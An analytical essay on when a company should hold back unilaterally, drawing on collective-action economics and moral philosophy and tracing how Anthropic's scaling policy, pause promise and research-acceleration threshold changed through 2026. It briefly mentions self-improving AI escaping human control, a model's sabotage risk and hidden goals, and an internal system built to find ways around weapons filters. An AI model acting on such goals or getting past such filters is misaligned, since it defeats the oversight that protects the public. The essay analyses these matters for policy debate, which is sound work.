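A company that can only guess how far ahead it is must still decide whether holding back is worth what it would lose. The reasons for holding back differ in how much restraint they justify and in what would overturn them. For example, a country that cuts emissions for its own benefit will stop when the next cut would cost more than it gains. A chemist who refuses on principle to make weapons won't change her mind just because a colleague took the job.

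### A large actor's own interest

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the self-interested case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He expected most large groups to free-ride, like the players in MacKay's game. The exception is what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. If the good is worth B to the whole group and costs C, and the largest member receives a share s of the benefit, Barrett's condition for acting alone becomes

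sB > C.

Suppose a country can prevent 900 million dollars of harm worldwide by giving up an activity worth 300 million to it. If 40 percent of the harm would have fallen on its own people, it saves 360 million, a net gain of 60 million. If only 25 percent would have, it saves 225 million, less than the activity is worth, so it continues even though stopping would leave the world 600 million better off. Displacement, in which other countries take up some of the activity, makes restraint less likely to pay. If they take up 30 percent, the saving of 360 million falls to 252 million, which is less than the 300 million given up.

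The case for President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons rested partly on self-interest. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that such weapons added little to a nuclear power's strength but could give small states a cheap way to kill on a vast scale. The United States therefore stood to gain more than most from discouraging them.

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser extended the theory in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to goods that members can supply in any amount. Suppose two allies together get a benefit of 30q − q²/2 from q units of defence, each unit costs 6, and the larger ally receives 60 percent of the benefit. Another unit is worth 0.6(30 − q) to the larger ally, which covers the cost until q reaches 20. It is worth 0.4(30 − q) to the smaller ally, which covers the cost only until q reaches 15. Since the larger ally buys 20 units,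 the smaller buys none. The larger ally pays the full cost and ends with a net benefit of 120, while the smaller ends with 160. The best amount for the pair would be 24 units.

Olson and Zeckhauser found the expected pattern in NATO's figures for 1964. The United States spent about 9 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg less than 2 percent. Portugal, one of the poorest members, was an exception. It spent nearly 8 percent because it was fighting to keep its African colonies, a purpose its allies did not share.

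Some scholars concluded that the world needs a dominant power to supply public goods, and that cooperation decays when that power declines. Duncan Snidal disputed this in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that a few mid-sized states can together supply a public good that none would supply alone. Suppose the two largest countries receive 30 and 25 percent of the 900 million dollar benefit, or 270 and 225 million. Neither would pay the full 300 million dollar cost alone, but if they split it equally, they gain 120 and 75 million. Neither can free-ride, because the arrangement collapses if either withdraws. A dominant actor's decline can increase cooperation, because the others can no longer hope that it will pay for everything. Snidal also warned that a state strong enough to supply a public good alone may be strong enough to make others pay for it.

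Self-interest is a dependable reason for restraint, but it justifies very little restraint when most of the harm would fall on other people. This is a particular problem for companies. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an initial valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars when it went public in November 2026. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause 100 trillion dollars of harm. Anthropic's owners could lose at most 1.5 percent of that through their shares. A pause that lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a trillion dollars to the world and 15 billion to the owners. If the pause cost the owners 20 billion, they would do better to refuse it, even though the world would gain fifty times that amount.

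Investors who own shares in many industries have a larger stake in avoiding disaster, and the people who run an AI company could die in one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Anyone who believes that has a selfish reason to slow down if doing so would reduce the risk.

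### Good effects on others

An actor whose own benefit from restraint is too small to justify it may still hold back for everyone else's sake. It then has to estimate how much of the activity others will take over, how many will follow its example, and how long its restraint will delay the danger. Economists can put a range on how much of a cut in Norwegian oil production other producers would replace, because oil has a world price and decades of sales records. Nobody has comparable data on how AI companies respond when one of them pauses.

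Without data, an actor can choose the guesses that suit it. In a June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause, but held that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less because its rivals would pull ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing three days before the report. Anthropic may have been right about lone pauses, but its conclusion was also the least costly one for its business.

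A company can use a pause to test whether others will follow, and so rely less on guesswork. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends such a pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Defining a pause to suit its own teams is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the company can adapt the terms later as others join.

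The option to resume makes a unilateral pause much easier to justify. Suppose a general pause would be worth 60 units to the world, and a company that stops for three months does 4 units of harm if no one follows, because less careful rivals catch up. If q is the chance that the others join, stopping is worthwhile when 60q is greater than 4(1 − q), which means q must be above about 6 percent. If the company instead stopped for good, and the harm from having no followers were 40 units, q would have to be above 40 percent.

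Irving was answering an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that argued against unilateral pauses. Irving also denies that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same problem, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really paused, and it would lose revenue every day while it did so.

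### Refusing to take part

Some people refuse to contribute to a harm even when they expect their refusal to change nothing. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research harder.

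A utilitarian judges acts by their good and bad results, so must tell George to accept. His family would be better off and weapons development would go more slowly. Displacement is complete (k = 1) and the replacement is more hazardous than George, so his refusal would do net harm.

Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that utilitarians reach it far too easily. They hold George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions, and they count the convictions he has built his life on as one preference among many. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own acts.

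Critics call George's refusal morally self-indulgent, because it does nothing for the people the weapons kill. Williams replied in a later essay that someone who refuses to make weapons is normally thinking about the weapons and their victims, and is self-indulgent only if the thought of his own purity moves him. This reply defends George's motive but not the outcome of his refusal, and the outcome matters more as the stakes rise. Williams himself accepted that a man should probably kill one of twenty prisoners if a captain would otherwise kill them all.

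The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a choice like George's in 1944. He had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up the attempt, he resigned. The project went on without him, and the United States had a working bomb the next summer. Almost all his colleagues had started with the same justification, but they stayed after it no longer applied. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

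### Whether someone else really will do it

George's colleague was using the replaceability argument. Defenders of the British slave trade also used it in the 1790s, when Britain carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other nation. They argued that if Britain gave up the trade, the French or the Dutch would take it over. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered in the House of Commons in April 1792 that the evil would never end if every nation waited for the rest to agree, and that other nations could excuse themselves by pointing to Britain.

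Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Defenders of the trade had argued that other countries would carry it on if Britain stopped, and they were partly right. Traders from other countries carried about three million more people across the Atlantic, and Britain spent decades trying to stop them with treaties and its navy. But Pitt was right that every slave-trading nation could use the same excuse at once.

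The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Someone who says "it makes no difference" may mean that his contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, he leaves one person hungry. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, which adds up to one whole meal.

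Someone who says that holding back alone makes no difference may mean that somebody else will do the same thing if he doesn't. Adding up the harm he would do doesn't answer this argument. If one bandit leaves a villager's beans and another bandit takes them, the first bandit's restraint feeds nobody. The claim is true when a willing substitute has the skill and the money, can start soon, and isn't already doing as much as he can.

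Williams stipulated that these conditions hold for George. In a real labour market, the chemist who took the post might leave another weapons laboratory, which would then need a replacement. If qualified chemists were scarce, one of the posts would stay empty or go to somebody less able. The claim can also be false at first and become true later. American stem-cell scientists needed several years to replace the work that the federal government had declined to fund.

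The replaceability argument can also be true for everyone who uses it, even though the harm is avoidable. Suppose three companies can each build a dangerous technology. Building it is worth 10 to a company, but if anyone builds it, every company suffers a harm of 30. If at least one rival builds, a company ends with −20 if it builds and −30 if it abstains, so it builds. If both rivals abstain, it ends with −20 if it builds and 0 if it abstains, so it abstains. The companies can therefore settle into all building or all abstaining. If all three build, each can truthfully say that the technology would have arrived without it, but each is 20 worse off than if all had abstained.

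A company in this position doesn't need to be certain that its rivals will abstain before it does. If p is the chance that both rivals will abstain, the company loses 30(1 − p) on average by abstaining and 20 by building, so it should abstain when p is above one third. If all three companies put the chance at 20 percent, all three build, and each takes the result as proof that its forecast was right. A visible pause by one company could change the others' forecasts.

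If being the only builder is instead worth 40, a company gains 10 by building even after both rivals have stopped, so its rivals' building is not its only reason to build. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position. One can find out which game a company is playing by asking whether it would stop if its rivals verifiably stopped.

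Some of the people who build AI seem to think that others would replace them if they stopped. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", Axios reports. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, says developers keep going because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies. The replaceability argument covers only the second motive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", according to TheWrap.

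### The duties of those who made the risk

Pitt also told the Commons that Britain should go first because no other European nation was so deep in the guilt of the slave trade, and none was so likely to serve as an example if it gave up the trade. Governments combined similar grounds in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, in which developed countries accepted a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

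Past harm and present power can both be challenged as reasons for one actor to hold back. Factory owners who burned coal in 1850 could not have known that they were warming the planet, and their descendants did not choose to burn it. Having power is not a fault, so a careful laboratory may ask why it should bear the burden of others' carelessness.

Past ignorance is a weak excuse for countries that kept polluting after they understood the harm and still enjoy the wealth that pollution brought. The duty that comes with power does not depend on blame. A strong swimmer who passes a drowning child ought to help even though he didn't push the child in, while a weak swimmer may not have to. But this duty depends on what the rescuer can achieve and what he must sacrifice, so judging it again requires estimates of displacement, imitation and delay.

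A company that knowingly creates a danger has a stronger duty to reduce it, because the people it endangers never agreed to the risk. Critics of Anthropic apply this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accuses the company of "kickstarting and accelerating" the pursuit of it. But a duty to reduce a danger need not require stopping work. A company whose models might misbehave has to keep enough staff and computing power to study and repair them. Anthropic goes much further and holds that it should stay at the frontier.

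### The case for staying in front

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's middle course is a "race to the top", the hope that one company's visible safety practices will push competitors to match them. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may adopt its practices to win recruits or customers. Its detailed risk reports can also help the public oversee the whole industry. In his November essay, Amodei denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

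In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. thezvi reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Leading developers also have the strongest models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive or act on their own in any significant way. Studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, so he thinks extra time is now worth having. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states.

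Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, which could cancel the benefit of the leader's example. If that example cut the risk from every developer by a fifth, a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would fall to 16 percent. If the faster race then raised the risk by a quarter, it would return to 20 percent. Nobody has measured either effect.

As evidence of good faith, Amodei told Calvin about choices that had cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to block some legitimate biologists. It refuses to sell AI services to companies controlled from China. In February 2026 it also refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, accepting a damaging dispute with the Defense Department. Anthropic said the resulting restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, according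 to Fudan University.

These choices suggest that the company will give up income for its principles. They are weaker evidence of a race to the top, which requires competitors to follow. As far as Amodei knows, Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to Chinese-controlled firms and is still the only one. There is more evidence of others following its promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei notes that the White House accord, which six companies signed in September, advocated similar steps.

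### Why critics want Anthropic to stop

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

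More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks report. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* observes that some of the coalition want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster. This disagreement limited what they could demand together. They ask the public to reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they don't ask the company to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre, one of the signatories, does want Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improving AI at once, and to push for a law that makes its competitors do the same.

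Much of the accusation rests on Anthropic's own documents. In February the company dropped its commitment to pause alone, and it told prospective investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, which may give it an advantage over competitors. The signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less convincing, since it published the revised policy. Calvin also complained about deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi, Amodei answered that the deals were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, but agreed that the remark could have been handled better.

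None of this settles whether a careful company makes the outcome safer by racing. The Mint opinion column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why a sudden leap in AI capability would be safer if it happened first at Anthropic. That question is harder to answer because Hubinger has acknowledged in writing that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to find one, as TheWrap reports. If no developer knows how to control such a system, a careful company's system may be almost as dangerous as a careless one's. If so, h/g is close to 1, and Anthropic's restraint would lower the risk unless rivals replaced nearly all of the work it gave up.

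Anthropic's example may also encourage others to build AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argues that a company known for worrying about AI makes it acceptable for anybody to build it (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Critics and supporters of Anthropic agree that others copy a prominent company, but disagree about whether rivals copy its precautions or its decision to build.

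The case for staying in front also has no obvious stopping point. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large an American lead over China would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project because his reason for joining depended on a condition that could stop being true. A company that says it will slow down once it is "far enough" ahead, but gives no figure, can keep racing indefinitely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment.

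Carlsmith (2026) wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. He argues that anyone who accepts that human survival might require holding AI back, but still rejects doing so, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He therefore wants governments and companies to build the means to slow down, even if they don't yet use them. He also fears that badly designed restraint could concentrate power, cede ground to authoritarian states, or let progress build up and then arrive all at once.

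The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would pause immediately and then negotiate with China. Lifland writes that if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

By Kydd's logic, a pause by the leading country would be a good signal that it doesn't want to dominate others through AI, because a government that did would lose a great deal by stopping while it was ahead. Chinese officials might still dismiss the pause, as Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, by arguing that the United States stopped only because its lead meant it would lose little by pausing. Gorbachev weakened that objection only by repeatedly extending his halt, which lasted eighteen months, but ChinaTalk puts the whole American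 lead in AI at six to seven months.

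## What keeps restraint in place and what ends it

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has not yet had to make that decision, and he can mean the promise now and still find it unattractive when the time comes. By then the company will already have gained the trust that the promise earned, and keeping the promise will bring only losses.

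### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants the best for its people and chooses the best policy afresh at every moment can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, because people act on what they expect it to do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there and the government spends nothing on dams, so the government announces that it will never protect the plain. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they build there anyway. The government meant what it said and has learned nothing new, yet it can't carry out its best plan. Economists call this time inconsistency.

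In a slightly simplified version of the argument, S is the total benefit to society, π is the policy the government will carry out later, and x is what people do beforehand in the expectation of that policy. A small change in the planned policy changes S by

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ).

The first term is the policy's direct effect, and the second is its effect through people's expectations. After people have acted, x can no longer change, so a government that chooses again considers only the first term. Refusing to build dams deters builders only before the houses go up.

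Promises of restraint can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI company promises to pause if its models reach a certain level before its safeguards are ready. As long as people believe the promise, the company gains 10 from eager recruits, friendly officials and rivals who make similar promises. It would lose 6 by pausing and 2 in reputation by breaking the promise.

| Choice | Gain from the promise | Cost when the time comes | Result |
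|---|---|---|---|
| Never promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise and pause | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Promise and carry on | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The company does better by promising to pause and then pausing than by never promising. But when the time comes to pause, it already has the 10 it gained from the promise. It would lose 6 by pausing and only 2 by breaking the promise, so it carries on. If everyone foresees this, nobody believes the promise, and the company gains nothing from it. The company would therefore benefit from making its promise harder to break. If it stood to lose more than 6 by breaking the promise, it would pause, others could rely on that in advance, and it would end with 4.

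It is hard to know beforehand how much a company will lose by pausing. If the company raises the penalty for breaking its promise to 7, it will keep the promise when a pause would mean a loss of 6, but break it if rivals catch up and the loss rises to 12. A promise that is hard to break can also do harm, because the company would have to pause even if a careless rival was about to overtake it.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government abandons its plan without having learned anything new. Real actors that give up restraint usually say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes they are right. One way to judge this justification is to ask whether they could have foreseen the new circumstances when they promised restraint.

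### Ways to make a promise harder to break

A commitment device penalizes an actor for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. The most thorough kind destroys the means of breaking the promise. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States destroyed its stockpile between 1971 and 1973 and turned laboratories at Fort Detrick over to cancer research. A president who changed his mind would have needed years to rebuild the program. Even so, CIA officials secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee revealed in 1975. AI companies can't easily destroy their means in this way, because their ordinary products need the same chips and researchers as the risky systems.

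A public pledge restrains an actor because breaking it would be embarrassing. It works best when anyone can tell whether the actor has broken it, so actors usually escape their pledges through vague wording or later revision. An actor can also pledge only what it would find easy. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October and took it off its list of goals on 19 October. The deadline may well have sped up useful work, but a pledge to do more safety research is much easier to keep than a pledge to stop building the product.

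If someone inside an organization holds a veto, anyone who wants to break a promise must persuade them first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this requirement over the trust's objections, though the trust's power to appoint directors makes that less likely.

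People can also overrule a veto-holder. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the conditional promises that AI companies make. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay if necessary. Such a promise is easy to sign because it requires little of the company until a model reaches the trigger. It also gives the company a reason to doubt that a model has reached it. Karnofsky proposes testing models on tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones, such as guiding an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. A company would struggle to explain away a pass, but the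 test would be slow and expensive.

A developer could in principle sign a contract with an investor or customer that requires it to pause and to pay damages if it doesn't. But the two parties can rewrite the contract whenever both want to, and the public, which bears the risk, is not a party to it. A developer can also warn investors that it may hold back. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that a letter from Anthropic's founders to investors acknowledged that safe development might require slower progress in capabilities. Such a warning makes restraint easier, since shareholders who bought after it have less ground for complaint, but it doesn't make a promise harder to break.

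Outside inspection makes it harder to break a promise in secret. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings, and removed most of the reasoning behind one of the main estimates. But METR could disclose that there were gaps and whether its conclusions depended on them.

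Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the omitted details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is plausible, but a company could also use it to hide a broken promise. Anthropic has since given some evaluators access similar to its employees'. Evaluators who can report on the work but not stop it still depend on someone else to act.

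### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy relied on most of these devices, and each of them weakened over time. The first version, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from biological laboratories. More capable models needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them in time. GovAI quotes Anthropic describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

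The promise had an escape clause, a term that lets an actor relax its restraint under stated conditions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The much broader second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also make the case to the American government for regulation. Careless rivals were the most likely reason a pause would hurt Anthropic, so the clause excused it from its promise in the situation where others would most need to rely on that promise.

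In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists times in the first year when it fell short of the letter of the rules. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses had created little risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. The second version of the policy lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

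In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of security, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as rogue employees, from the threats that level had to stop. It said that few employees could steal a model, so insider theft added little to a risk that came mainly from large numbers of users. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but together they moved decisions from written rules to the company's judgement.

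Under a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force before 2026, a temporary fix could replace a pause. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Even so, the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed increasingly accurate filters against biological and chemical weapons to meet the third level, and it put them into use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the policy's form within months, adopting broadly similar frameworks, and eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea.

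Anthropic's example was only one reason safety frameworks spread. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks around the time of another summit in 2024. A company also gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing. The spread is good evidence that companies copy each other's documents, but no company ever had to show that it would stop training for months because of a framework.

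### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had become hard to place on either side of a threshold. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

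The political climate had also turned towards competition and economic growth. Some of the safeguards the policy would eventually have required were more than any single company could provide. RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The main reason was the collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

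Semafor reports that a board member described Anthropic's old approach as tying the company "to the mast", after Ulysses, whose sailors tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead". But Ulysses asked to be tied up because he expected to want to escape, and Anthropic could likewise have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not follow, since it wrote an escape clause for an extreme version of that situation. Its stronger excuse is that the tests proved ambiguous, which it says it had not anticipated.

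A company also has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when doing so would mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic cited this incentive as an argument against its earlier policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Had the model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it was not pursuing dangerous goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, set at the level of the higher one.

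Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply hiding the problem. But outsiders could not tell whether it ruled as it did because of the evidence or to avoid the consequences of ruling the other way.

GovAI's researchers at first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting in a report that a risk is too high and releasing the model anyway would attract less attention than breaking a pledge to pause. A real pause might also have pushed governments to act. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that many people had thought the old promise was firmer than its escape clause allowed, and that Anthropic had failed to correct this impression.

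In the policy's favour, the researchers cited the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. No other frontier company published such reasoning in a structured form. Anthropic had also kept all its existing safeguards. The researchers thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow.

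Their verdict assumes that Anthropic would have broken the promise. If so, the promise had little value except to those it misled. But a company unsure whether it would pause could also have made the promise harder to break, for example by giving the trust a veto over any use of the escape clause. GovAI itself suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have made unconditionally, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

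### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaces the pause with three commitments, in its Appendix A, that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to a "highly capable" model, which at that time meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
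| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed the competitors' protections | Yes, until it does so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises apply when Anthropic has a comfortable lead or when the whole industry is careful, but not in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the pause. If it were two months ahead of a careful rival and three months ahead of a careless one, it would have no clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, so the first commitment wouldn't apply. The second wouldn't apply because one rival is careless, so Anthropic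 would be free to carry on.

The commitments also require evidence that the company will rarely have, since rivals don't publish the abilities of their unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement. GovAI points out that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals fell short, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence is unclear, the weaker safeguards therefore now stay in place.

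Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause development or deployment even where the three commitments don't apply. Later in April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, the company rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, guarantees access to the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular staff had it. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and its own growth as reasons for the change.

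### Declaring that a threshold has been crossed

The same revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research twice. In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold required a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If a normal year of progress makes training nine times as effective, a year at double the pace makes it 81 times as effective, because two years' gains multiply. In July it decided that a steady overall pace would not cross the threshold, even if only AI tools kept it from slowing down. It also added a second way to cross the threshold: a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

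These distinctions soon mattered, because the estimated acceleration was so close to the threshold that small changes in the definition could decide whether it had been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the evidence METR had collected by November showed that Anthropic had crossed the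 threshold.

In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had missed one in the past and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

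This sequence gives some support to the argument that companies are more honest about crossing a threshold when crossing it requires less of them. The new policy required Anthropic to do ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development closely and get an outside review, but not to pause. The declaration also appeared in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so securities law may have done as much as the new policy to prompt it. Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't check them.

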